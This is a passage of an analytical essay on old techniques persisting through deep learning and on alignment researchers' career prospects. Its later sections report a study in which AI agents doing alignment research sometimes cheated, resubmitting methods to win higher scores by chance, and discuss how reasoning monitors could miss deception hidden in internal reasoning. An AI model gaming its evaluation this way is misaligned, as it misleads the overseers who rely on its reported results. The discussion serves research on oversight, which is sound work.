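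The return to older shapes has continued. *Triangle Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2025) replaces the blobs with triangles, which graphics hardware was designed to draw. It builds partly on a 2025 paper on splatting with convex shapes. Andrea Vedaldi, the developer of VLFeat, is one of that paper's nine authors and has now followed vision research through at least two changes of method. Graphics researchers gained more than the alignment specialists did, because new methods made their knowledge of fast drawing more useful. The geometry programs that work out where each photograph was taken are still in use.

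### State-space models

Control engineers have used state-space models since around 1960 to describe systems such as circuits and aircraft. The model keeps a list of numbers, the state, that summarises everything about the past that matters for the future. In its simplest form, each step is

x_k = A × x_{k−1} + B × u_k, and y_k = C × x_k,

where u is the input, x is the state and y is the output. According to *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2025), a survey, engineers usually get the matrices A, B and C from the physics of the system or by statistical estimation. In deep learning, training sets them, and the inputs can be the words of a text.

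The basic version works badly as a network layer. Suppose the state is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = 1. An input of 1 leaves 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.00003 after a hundred, so its effect almost disappears. With A = 1.1, the same input grows to nearly 14,000 after a hundred steps. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) gives such exponential shrinking or growth as one explanation for the poor results. Earlier work by Gu had derived special A matrices that make the state a compressed record of the whole input so far. Replacing a random matrix with one of these raised accuracy from 60% to 98% on a test that feeds in images of digits one pixel at a time.

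The special matrices took too much computation to use, and the shortcuts that were fast in theory were numerically unstable. The 2021 model, S4, splits the matrix into two parts that are easier to handle and reduces the calculation to one that numerical analysts had studied thoroughly. It ran up to 30 times faster than its predecessor and used up to 400 times less memory. On a yes-or-no test with sequences of 16,384 steps, S4 was right 88% of the time, while every earlier model had done no better than guessing.

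S4 can also compute the same outputs in two ways. With A = 0.9, for example, the third output is 0.81u₀ + 0.9u₁ + u₂. A program can update the state one step at a time, which suits generating text, or apply the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on to the whole sequence at once, which suits training on parallel hardware.

Gu, Goel and Ré, all in Stanford's computer science department, adapted a method from control theory. They name the field as a source and start from its standard equations. They were newcomers who had read about the method, and much of their contribution was making it trainable.

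Later state-space models have drawn further on control theory. S4 used many small systems, each with one input and one output. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, replaced them with a single system with several inputs and outputs, and scored 98.5% on the 16,384-step test. Mamba, a later model, lets the input change the matrices at each step, which control theorists call a time-varying system. The 2026 version, Mamba-3, also moved to several inputs and outputs, according to *State-space models through the lens of ensemble control* (2026). *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) adds feedback, which is central to control engineering. Its appendix explains state-space models from the beginning, presumably because many deep learning researchers never studied them.

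Control theorists mostly began studying the new state space networks after computer scientists had built the leading models. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger, 2024), a "gentle introduction" written by control theorists for others in their field, appeared three years after S4. The 2026 paper on ensemble control goes further and treats training itself as a control problem, with the network's parameters as the controls. Its acknowledgements thank Albert Gu, so the two fields are now in contact.

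### How long did the ideas wait?

| Idea | In use from | In deep learning from | Who brought it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alignment | 1993 | 2014 | Neural network researchers who had read the translation literature |
| Summing over HMM paths | 1970s | 2006 | Neural network researchers who knew the speech methods |
| Deformable parts | 2009 | 2014 | Experts in part models |
| Volume rendering and splatting | 1990s or earlier | 2020 and 2023 | Probably graphics researchers, at least for splatting |
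| State-space models | About 1960 | 2021 | Computer scientists who had read control theory |

These ideas came back after gaps of five to about sixty years, but all of them stayed in use in the meantime. Translation systems aligned words until neural systems replaced them, and control engineers never stopped using state-space models. The ideas took time to return because they had to be carried from one field to another, or because networks were not yet good enough to use them.

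Statistical translation comes closer to being an abandoned idea. According to Brown and colleagues, Warren Weaver proposed it in 1949, researchers soon gave it up for philosophical and theoretical reasons, and IBM's group returned to it around 1988. Brown and colleagues doubted that continuing the work would have helped, since the best computers of Weaver's day were about as powerful as a digital watch of 1993.

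Preserving the older expertise would probably have made little difference in most of the five cases. Experts in part models combined them with learned features within a year of those features arriving, but found that parts no longer added much. The handwriting researchers of the mid-1990s already understood both recurrent networks and HMMs, but their combination of the two did not take over speech recognition.

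State-space models are the best candidate for an older idea that expertise could have brought into deep learning sooner. Deep learning researchers lacked a suitable matrix and a stable way of calculating with it, and both problems were close to what control theorists and numerical analysts already knew. But there were many active control theorists in the 2010s, so the shortage was of people who worked in both fields. Funding more specialists to stay in control theory would not necessarily have produced such people.

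All five ideas are also successes, so they make old ideas look more likely to return than they are. A fair estimate would have to include ideas like aspect graphs, which had experts too but are on the Illinois list of dead ends in vision.

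## Where did handcrafted methods hold out?

People kept using some older methods directly while deep learning took over elsewhere. The clearest case in 2026 is 3D reconstruction from photographs, where programs built on SIFT still find the most precise camera positions when there are many photographs and they overlap well. Gradient-boosted trees, long the standard method for tables of data, have lost their lead on small tables. A word-counting formula for text search and a hand-designed summary of sound for speech recognition also held out, but the evidence for them is older.

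### Tables and gradient-boosted trees

A bank's table of past loans has a row for each borrower and columns for things like income, type of job and missed payments. Because somebody chose each column, much of the feature engineering is done before training starts.

A decision tree predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one column of a table. Gradient boosting adds together many small trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose four flats cost 100, 120, 200 and 260 thousand euros. The program starts by predicting the average, 170, for all of them. The first tree tests whether a flat is larger than 60 square metres, then subtracts 60 from the predictions for the two small flats and adds 60 for the two large ones, giving 110, 110, 230 and 230. The errors are now 10, 10, 30 and 30. If the second and fourth flats have balconies, a tree that tests for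 balconies can add 20 to those two predictions and subtract 20 from the others, which leaves every error at 10. Real programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost use hundreds of trees and apply only part of each correction.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 tabular datasets, using at most 10,000 training rows from each in the main tests. They tried about 400 settings of each method on each dataset. Trees did better no matter how many of these settings the researchers allowed, and they were also faster. Several earlier papers had claimed that new networks matched trees, but most of those networks seemed to fail on datasets their designers had not used.

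The team then altered the tables to find out why trees won:

- They smoothed the values that the models had to learn. This made trees clearly worse and barely affected networks, which suggests that real tables contain sudden jumps that networks of the time missed.
- They removed the least useful columns. A boosted-tree model lost little accuracy even without half of them, so many columns carry almost no information, and such columns hurt simple networks more than trees.
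- They also blamed the fact that a simple network learns equally well from the original columns and from blends of them. It therefore gains nothing from knowing that income and age are separate quantities, whereas a tree questions one real column at a time.

### How networks took over small tables

TabPFN got around the shortage of data by training a transformer on a huge number of artificial tables. A user gives it the rows with known answers together with the new rows, and it predicts the missing answers without further training. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from its developers, TabPFN's second version, published in *Nature* in 2025, was the first such model to beat tuned boosted trees on standard tests, and it handled up to 10,000 rows.

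Researchers call these models tabular foundation models. In *TabArena* (2025), which compared 16 models on 51 tables, they and other neural networks matched or beat boosted trees. By September 2026 the TabArena ranking covered 89 methods, and the strongest variant of *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) was first. It beat the best method that wasn't a foundation model, also a neural network, in 96% of comparisons.

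These figures come from the company that sells TabPFN, but others have reported similar results. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost at predicting loan defaults on 13 of 14 tables. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a rating of 1,518 for a rival model on 103 tables, compared with 1,000 for XGBoost with its default settings. The ratings work like those in chess, so on the usual scale a 518-point lead means winning about 95% of the time. However, XGBoost is easier to beat with its default settings, since it improves with tuning.

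In the spring of 2026, foundation models still had trouble with tables that had more than 100,000 training rows or grouped data. Data are grouped when the model has to make predictions for, say, a hospital or country that is missing from its training rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested three foundation models against eight conventional methods on 142 tables. At least one foundation model won or tied for first on 70% of the tables, but they clearly lost on 42. The team found that only size and grouping mattered after allowing for the tables' other properties. Some members of the team also developed TabPFN, which makes the finding more believable because it counted against their own product.

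TabPFN-3.5 came first overall on the same benchmark, but conventional networks tuned separately for each table remained ahead on large, grouped and time-ordered data. Its developers report that it matched the best rivals on grouped data in tables of up to 100,000 rows. This result is less certain because they gave the model the group labels, a slight departure from the benchmark's rules.

Boosted trees may keep a role because they take little compute to run. Foundation models need no tuning, but they take more compute to make predictions. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) describes a compromise that trains boosted trees to imitate a foundation model, so that the result runs on an ordinary processor.

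### Reconstructing a scene from photographs

A structure-from-motion program takes photographs of a building and works out where each camera was and where the visible points of the building are. COLMAP, the most widely used one, does this in three steps, none of which requires training data.

**Feature matching.** The program finds SIFT points in every photograph and looks for points in different photographs with similar descriptions. SIFT is still the standard choice for this step more than twenty years after David Lowe described it in full, according to *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026).

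**Outlier rejection.** Many matches are wrong, because one window looks much like another. The program picks a few matches at random, calculates the relative position of the two cameras that would explain them, and counts how many other matches agree. It repeats this many times and keeps the position that the most matches agree with. Five matches are enough for one attempt if the program knows the cameras' focal lengths. If 60% of the matches are correct, the chance that all five are correct is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The chance that 100 attempts all fail to draw five correct matches is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%.

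**Bundle adjustment.** The program then adjusts all the cameras and points together to make this total as small as possible:

Σ_i Σ_k |x_ik − P_i(X_k)|²

Here X_k is the estimated position of point k in space, P_i(X_k) is where it should appear in photograph i, and x_ik is where it actually appears. Suppose a point is 5 metres in front of a camera and 0.5 metres to the right, and the focal length is 1,000 pixels. It should appear 1,000 × 0.5 / 5 = 100 pixels to the right of the image centre. If SIFT detected it at 102, the error is 2 pixels. Moving the point 1 centimetre to the right would remove this error, but the same point appears in other photographs, where the move might increase the error. COLMAP adds photographs one at a time and repeats the adjustment as it goes.

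The method fails when there is little to match, as with blank walls or photographs that barely overlap. It can also wrongly merge the identical sides of a building.

### Learned reconstruction against COLMAP

*VGGT* (2025) introduced a transformer that takes in all the photographs and outputs the cameras and the scene in a single pass, without bundle adjustment. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (Meza, Oswald and Sattler, 2026) compared VGGT and its successors with COLMAP on 25 scenes whose camera positions are known to the millimetre. The table gives the share of photographs for which each system found the camera's direction and position to within two error limits.

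| System | Within 1° and 5 cm | Within 5° and 10 cm | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 10.8% | 44.3% | 2 seconds |
| π³ | 22.4% | 62.4% | 3 seconds |
| Depth Anything 3 | 47.2% | 78.4% | 2 seconds |
| VGGT-Ω | 55.5% | 84.6% | 2 seconds |
| COLMAP | 77.4% | 83.1% | 88 seconds |

COLMAP is well ahead under a strict limit, but VGGT-Ω has passed it under a loose one. The learned systems improved very quickly, with only 14 months between VGGT (March 2025) and VGGT-Ω (May 2026). These photographs suited COLMAP because they overlapped well and the lighting was steady.

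The number of photographs matters too. Pan and his co-authors tested both approaches on tourists' photographs of landmarks, taken with different cameras in different light. Systems are scored out of 100 on placing pairs of cameras correctly to within 3 degrees. The classical program is GLOMAP, a relative of COLMAP that places all the cameras at once.

| Photographs per set | GLOMAP with SIFT | π³ | Pan and colleagues' combination |
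|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.6 | 46.2 | 54.3 |
| 10 | 50.1 | 39.7 | 58.0 |
| 25 | 64.4 | 36.6 | 63.5 |
| All | 76.9 | 35.2 | 73.0 |

Extra photographs give the classical program more measurements to check against one another. The learned system got worse with more photographs. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the system comparing every image with every other, which makes relevant information harder to pick out. With several thousand photographs, the learned systems ran out of memory.

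Their combination uses a network to reconstruct small groups of overlapping photographs, joins the groups with older averaging methods, and finishes with bundle adjustment on SIFT points and extra points from the network. Meza and colleagues got good results from a simpler version. They took VGGT-Ω's camera positions, matched each photograph only with its neighbours, and ran bundle adjustment. For one outdoor scene this took 3 minutes, compared with 9 for COLMAP, and the resulting 3D model reproduced unseen photographs slightly better.

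Learned systems do better on scenes with moving people and cars, because COLMAP assumes that the scene stands still. In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that their system scored 40.0 on an animated film with known camera positions, while MegaSaM, which combines learned depth estimates with optimisation, scored 22.5. They did not include COLMAP in that comparison.

They did use COLMAP to make the training data. Starting from about 40 million internet videos, they matched points with SIFT and several learned methods, then ran COLMAP's bundle adjustment. To reject bad reconstructions, they designed features by hand, such as the smoothness of the camera's path, and trained XGBoost, CatBoost and a random forest on 1,000 examples they had labelled themselves. About 800,000 videos remained. So one of the strongest learned systems of 2026 depended on older methods for its training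 data.

In *ORBIT++* (2026), a test on difficult videos, a version of VGGT for long sequences had a slightly lower average error than COLMAP but failed 94.7% of the time under the strictest criterion. *When pose graphs are not enough* (2026) still describes COLMAP as the default way to prepare photographs for splatting. *Refin3R* (2026) describes learned reconstruction as weak in precision and on unfamiliar scenes.

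### Counting words in text search

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by how often they contain the words of a search. Each word t in the search adds

IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

to a document's score. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. People set k and b by hand or tune them, and 1.2 and 0.75 are common choices. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In one common version it is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where n of the N documents contain the word.

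Suppose someone searches 1,000 documents for "penicillin dose". If 10 documents contain "penicillin" and 100 contain "dose", the IDF values are 4.56 and 2.30. A document of average length that contains each word once scores 4.56 + 2.30 = 6.86. Another of the same length that contains "dose" ten times but never "penicillin" scores only 2.30 × 1.96 = 4.51, because each repetition adds less than the one before. If the first document were twice the average length, its score would fall to 4.87, because a long text is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

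BM25 needs no training, and a program can record in advance which documents contain each word. But BM25 can't match "dose" with "how much to take". Neural retrievers try to do this by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

*BEIR* (2021) compared ten search systems on 18 data sets from varied subjects, without training them on those subjects. BM25 did reliably well, and often beat neural retrievers that turned the query and the document into lists of numbers and compared those. Networks that compared the query with the document in more detail did best on average, but needed far more computing. Neural retrievers may have improved in the five years since, so this result doesn't show how they compare with BM25 in 2026.

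More recently, *Beyond IID* compared a strong neural text encoder with TF-IDF on tables with text columns. TF-IDF is a simpler relative of BM25 that also counts words and weights them by rarity. The encoder gave better predictions for short texts, while TF-IDF generally gave better ones for long texts. The BeyondArena team, which ran the comparison, had cut the encoder's description of each text to 32 numbers, which may have lost much of the longer texts' content.

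BM25 can also work alongside a neural retriever. It can quickly pick a few hundred candidates for a slower network to reorder. Alternatively, both methods can run and their rankings can be merged, for example by giving each document 1 / (60 + rank) points from each list. A document that comes third in one list and second in the other gets 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.032 points, while one that comes first and fortieth gets 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.026. The merged ranking therefore favours documents that both methods rank highly.

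### The log-mel spectrum in speech recognition

Deep networks took over the scoring of sounds and later the whole path from audio to text, but most still received a handcrafted input, the log-mel spectrum. To compute it, a program measures how much energy a short stretch of sound has at each frequency, adds up the energy within a few dozen overlapping bands, and takes the logarithm of each total. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing:

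mel = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + frequency / 700)

The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers 133 mels, while the step from 4,000 to 4,100 hertz covers only 24. So the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.

Researchers tried to replace handcrafted mel filters with learned filters that take in the raw waveform. The waveform is hard to learn from because shifting a recording by a fraction of a millisecond changes all its numbers but not how it sounds. According to *Recent Progresses in Deep Learning based Acoustic Models (Updated)* (2018), only one of several early attempts improved on log-mel input, and only slightly. Also in 2018, *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform* reported the first learned filters to beat a strong mel system on clean speech with a large vocabulary.

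In *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition* (2018), the network learned filters spaced along a curve similar to the mel scale, though with more of them at low frequencies. Because the handcrafted scale was already close to the learned one, there was little room for improvement.

The survey *Deep Learning for Audio Signal Processing* (2019) called the log-mel spectrum the dominant input in deep learning for audio. It usually needed less data and training than raw sound to reach similar accuracy. By 2025 it had more competition. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025) lists learned filters and large networks pre-trained on audio alongside fixed mel filters, and proposes filters that change from moment to moment. These comparisons don't cover the leading recognisers of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the log-mel spectrum's advantage remains.

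### What kept the older methods in use

The four areas have less in common than one might expect.

| Area | Older method needs little training data | Exact constraints | Older method costs less to run | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tables with mixed columns | Yes | No | Yes | Foundation models lead |
| Photographs | Yes, none | Yes, geometry | No | COLMAP most precise with many overlapping photographs |
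| Text search | Yes, none | No | Yes | Strong in 2021, unclear since |
| Speech input | Yes | Partly, from hearing | Usually | Dominant in 2019, unclear since |

Small tables are the best test of these explanations. They had little data and columns of different kinds, and boosted trees needed little computation, yet the trees still lost their lead there. Having little data protected the older method only until someone found other data to learn from. TabPFN used artificial tables, much as R-CNN had used ImageNet. Designers could work on the problem of mixed columns once Grinsztajn and colleagues had described it. Boosted trees stayed in use because they needed little computation, but this did not keep them the most accurate.

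Exact constraints seem to give handcrafted methods stronger protection. Any proposed set of cameras and points has to agree with the photographs, and bundle adjustment can measure the disagreement to a fraction of a pixel and reduce it. A network's estimate is therefore a good starting point for bundle adjustment. This protection applies mainly where people need precision. VGGT-Ω is already ahead of COLMAP at the looser limit, and a network that improves enough could make the final adjustment unnecessary for many purposes.

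Four areas are too few to establish a rule, especially since people remember them because the older methods lasted there. HOG also needed no training data, but deep learning still replaced it in object detection.

### What staying did for careers

Nobody seems to have counted how specialists in these areas fared, so the evidence comes from a few well-known people, who eventually moved on from the older methods. Léo Grinsztajn, who led the 2022 study in favour of trees, was first author of the TabPFN-2.5 paper three years later. His co-author Gaël Varoquaux, a founder of the machine learning library scikit-learn, worked on TabICLv2, a competing foundation model. Their 2022 study had identified problems for network designers to solve, and they were well placed to help solve them.

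Johannes Schönberger, who wrote COLMAP, co-authored both VGGT-Ω and the combined system by Pan and colleagues, which appeared in the same month. Andrea Vedaldi also worked on VGGT-Ω, which learned from SIFT matches, so his knowledge of SIFT-era vision would have been useful.

Working in one of these areas probably helped researchers mainly by giving them time. Specialists in classifying photographs had about a year after AlexNet before rival groups overtook the old methods. Specialists in tabular data had about ten years, and those in camera geometry still use much of what they knew in 2012. Both groups could learn about neural networks while their own methods still produced publishable results. Less prominent researchers may have benefited less, since the people who moved smoothly had already created widely used software or benchmarks.

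## How far does this record apply to alignment researchers?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. They develop training methods, test systems' behaviour, study what happens inside networks, and work on theory about systems more capable than people.

The record of speech, vision and language researchers can give a starting estimate of how alignment researchers would fare if a change in how developers build AI systems made present alignment methods less useful. Most of those methods assume an LLM that learns first from text and then from feedback on its answers. If Richard Sutton is right and systems that keep learning from their own experience overtake LLMs, researchers might have no written reasoning to monitor and no fixed version to test.

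Alignment researchers have been through a similar but milder change. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how, in 2019, when reinforcement learning was the dominant approach, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun debated whether anyone could get AI to understand human values. LLMs have since learned a good deal about human values from text, so the question has shifted towards whether they act on them.

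### A starting estimate

The record has two quite different figures for how many researchers stay. At least 35% of the machine learning researchers that Bao and colleagues studied published at ICML or NeurIPS again after 2012, while about 77% of the language researchers Jurgens selected published on language again after 2020.

Much of the difference comes from who counted as a researcher. Bao's group included anyone with even one paper, while Jurgens followed only people who had concentrated on language. Someone with several alignment papers and no other speciality looks more like Jurgens's group, and someone who wrote one paper during a fellowship looks more like Bao's. A sensible starting estimate is therefore that about three in four committed alignment researchers would still be publishing in the field some years after a change.

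How far to move from that estimate depends on how closely alignment resembles the earlier fields.

### Would a benchmark show that the old methods had lost?

Researchers learned within a year or two from ImageNet and the yearly translation contest that their methods were behind. Alignment also has public tests, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something harmful. Such tests can show whether a new method reduces deception in a given model better than existing ones.

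Researchers can't directly test whether a method would keep a much more capable system safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that nobody can safely put such a system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. They say researchers must instead rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over.

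A new kind of AI could make a proxy unreliable without changing its scores. Suppose a monitor checks a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, and developers switch to a system that does most of its reasoning internally. The monitor flags nothing, which could mean that the system is honest or that the relevant reasoning no longer appears in the text.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physics recovered from that mistake because experiments could expose it, but they note that fields whose claims are harder to test correct themselves less reliably.

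The comparison is weakest on benchmarks, because alignment's are not as good as those machine learning had. Alignment researchers with outdated methods might therefore keep publishing and getting hired for longer than the SIFT specialists did, with less warning that they need to retrain. Even in machine learning, the penalty for sticking with old methods took two or three years to appear.

### Would there be time to retrain?

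Strong vision and translation groups took one or two years to become competitive using neural networks. Language students whose topics ChatGPT could handle had no such time to adapt. R. Thomas McCoy told Quanta Magazine that researchers are used to rivals overtaking a single project, but that ChatGPT overtook entire types of research.

Nobody can date the next change, but Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* offers a rule of thumb based on Lindy's law, the assumption that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In a common version, the chance that something *a* years old lasts at least *t* more years is

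a / (a + t).

The blog post estimates a 50% chance of another advance as big as deep learning within sixteen years. By the same formula, the chance of one within about five years is 25%. For an advance as big as LLMs, which are more recent, the post estimates a 25% chance within three years.

By the same rule, a student starting a five-year PhD now has a 5/21, or 24%, chance of seeing a change on the scale of deep learning before finishing. For a change on the scale of LLMs, the chance is over a third. The rule uses only the age of the current approach, so its estimates are reasonable for someone who knows nothing else, but they are a poor substitute for evidence about particular rivals to LLMs.

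Alignment methods would also lose value at different rates. A test that consists only of questions and scored answers should work on almost any AI that can answer. Research on reading a model's written reasoning depends on models writing out their reasoning.

### Would new jobs absorb people?

Researchers got through the earlier changes more easily because their fields were growing. Papers at \*ACL venues increased about ninefold between 2015 and 2025, and companies were hiring throughout. But companies mostly wanted people who already knew the new method, so growth helped newcomers who knew it more than experts in the old method.

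Alignment is growing too, and competition for its entry-level posts is already strong. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, by the writer's unpublished count. They are short training posts that don't guarantee a permanent job afterwards.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS, covers how hard it is to enter the field even though many organisations are hiring. The greatest demand has been for "iterators", who develop an existing research agenda through repeated experiments. That is starting to change as organisations grow and coding agents make the engineering easier.

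Demand for alignment work also has different sources. Companies hired deep learning experts because deep learning improved their products. Much of the money for alignment comes from AI companies' safety teams, governments and donors, whose spending depends partly on how worried they are. A new and poorly understood kind of AI might lead them to hire more people, which would be a better outcome than most SIFT experts could have expected.

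### Who controls the models?

Alignment researchers depend on companies much as language researchers did after GPT-3, but they can still do experiments that a university group could afford. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) mostly used open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each training run took about 30 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

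But their experiment on a nearly state-of-the-art model used an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, which they could use because they were working with Anthropic. If a company develops the next kind of AI and keeps it private, outside alignment researchers may have to wait for an open copy before they can start retraining.

### A young field

Chen and colleagues counted researchers as experienced if they had done at least a year of technical work on AI safety and had a paper on one of the problems in the study. The 28 they recruited had worked in the field for an average of 2.5 years. The machine learning researchers who stayed at ICML and NeurIPS after deep learning arrived had been publishing for about 15 years.

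The 28 participants weren't a random sample, and the most senior people may have been the least likely to take part. Still, 2.5 years would hardly count as experience in a mature field.

The most prolific machine learning researchers moved least from their earlier work. Few alignment researchers have as much earlier work to defend, because their careers have been short. But people early in their careers also have fewer permanent jobs, so if their methods were replaced, many alignment researchers would be as exposed as the students who were partway through a thesis when ChatGPT appeared.

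### People who have already crossed

Some alignment researchers have already seen deep learning displace their field's methods, because they came from language research. Julian Michael, who led the 2022 survey of language researchers' opinions, told Quanta Magazine that research after BERT had become a "scaling game", which he did not find interesting in itself. He also wrote a long rebuttal of Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus argument.

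Julian Michael, formerly of the NYU Center for Data Science, describes his approach to alignment in terms of formulating tasks, collecting data and evaluating results. His work on language was also about designing and annotating data. He later headed a safety laboratory at the data company Scale AI and now lists Meta as his employer.

Sam Bowman, then at New York University, often had to check results that other groups submitted to a language benchmark's leaderboard. He noticed that more and more of them came from scaling up simple or old ideas, and he began to wonder where that would lead. He moved to Anthropic, where he helped develop Petri, a program that tests models for bad behaviour in simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues used Petri in their study.

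Felix Binder made a bigger change, moving from cognitive science to Meta's alignment team. According to his MATS profile, he wants to use what he learns about current LLMs to shape future models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

Michael and Bowman changed problems but kept working on language models, and both brought skills in evaluation. This resembles the short moves that worked best for physicists. All three also ended up at companies. Nobody has counted the language researchers who tried to enter alignment and failed, so these careers show that the move is possible but not how often it succeeds. The move also required a growing neighbouring field, which displaced alignment researchers would need too.

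### When AI systems do the research

In every earlier change covered here, people ran the experiments on the new method, and the technology did not take over much of the research. When a neural network replaced hand-designed HOG features, for example, Ross Girshick and his colleagues still decided what to try and wrote the paper.

Chen and colleagues tested how close alignment is to that point. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours:

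1. An agent reads a survey of the published research and the other agents' results, and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checks the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.
4. The agent trains the model, and a separate program scores it.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. A method that raises a model's score from 0.40 to 0.85 closes 0.45 / 0.60 = 75% of the gap. The team combined three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, so an agent could not do well by ignoring one test. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. The team also disqualified methods that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

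The best methods improved all ten behaviours. They also did better than the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

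Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost around $128, not counting the GPUs. One researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours costs $1,200.

### How much did the agents really win by?

The agents saw their scores and tried again, while the researchers got a single attempt, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' score was also the best of about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it really was. The best of four human ideas would look about 3 points better.

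Anthropic reports in its summary that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 20% is the average of six people's proposals, while the 85% comes from the best method in each of several runs. Anthropic also says its best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60% to 70%.

Another test matters more for researchers' careers. The team gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced person's suggestion gave the agents no measurable advantage on these problems.

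They still relied on human expertise through the literature they had read. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, and in a single trial, removing the literature survey lowered the score by almost nine points. As with word alignment and attention, researchers' ideas carried over into the new system without the researchers' direct involvement.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on the early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65% of the gap on Petri's tests, while the released model closed 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and these tests covered only the ten failures.

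### What the study left to people

The team lists several limits. Everything in the study had a public benchmark or an automated test, so the results may not apply well to open-ended problems. The tests only approximate behaviour in real use, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The methods might have damaged abilities that the team did not measure. The 28 people may not have been the strongest alignment researchers, and those at leading companies would have more time and resources.

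The team's monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The team warns that a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why the rest of alignment could be harder to automate. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where experts can't agree on a clear standard. Deciding whether a pile of evidence shows that a new model is safe is very fuzzy. Human judgement about it is unreliable, and agents trained on that judgement would learn to make mistakes that people don't notice.

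Agents trained the same way may share blind spots. Suppose ten checks each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all miss the same flaws, it is 20%. Someone has to judge which case is closer to the truth, and adding more agents of the same kind doesn't help much.

This leaves human researchers with work that is important but uncomfortable, because they aren't very good at it either. It probably also needs fewer people than running the experiments did.

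### Do alignment researchers expect their expertise to last?

Alignment researchers disagree about how far this record applies to them, partly because they expect different kinds of AI. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that future AI will differ from today's and will be badly misaligned without a conceptual breakthrough. If he is right, skill in adjusting LLMs will lose much of its value. Binder plans on the assumption that knowledge of today's models can carry over.

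Others think the problem itself is shrinking. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no more progress on alignment. He wasn't predicting careers, but alignment expertise could also lose value if people came to think they didn't need much more of it. Speech and vision researchers never faced that possibility, because better recognisers made their fields more popular.

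### Rough expectations

The table gives rough judgements about what would happen to alignment researchers in the five years after a major change in how developers build AI. It assumes that people still do most of the research.

| Expectation | Rough chance | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Most researchers with several alignment papers still work on alignment | 75% | Funding could move elsewhere |
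| Skill in evaluation and experiments keeps more value than knowledge of one training method | 85% | New systems might defeat present tests |
| Students and fellows lose more than senior researchers | 70% | They can also switch more easily |
| Those who change methods publish less at first | 65% | Coding agents might shorten retraining |
| Those who change methods get noticeably more citations per paper | 40% | The rigidity penalty was small, and may need clear benchmarks |

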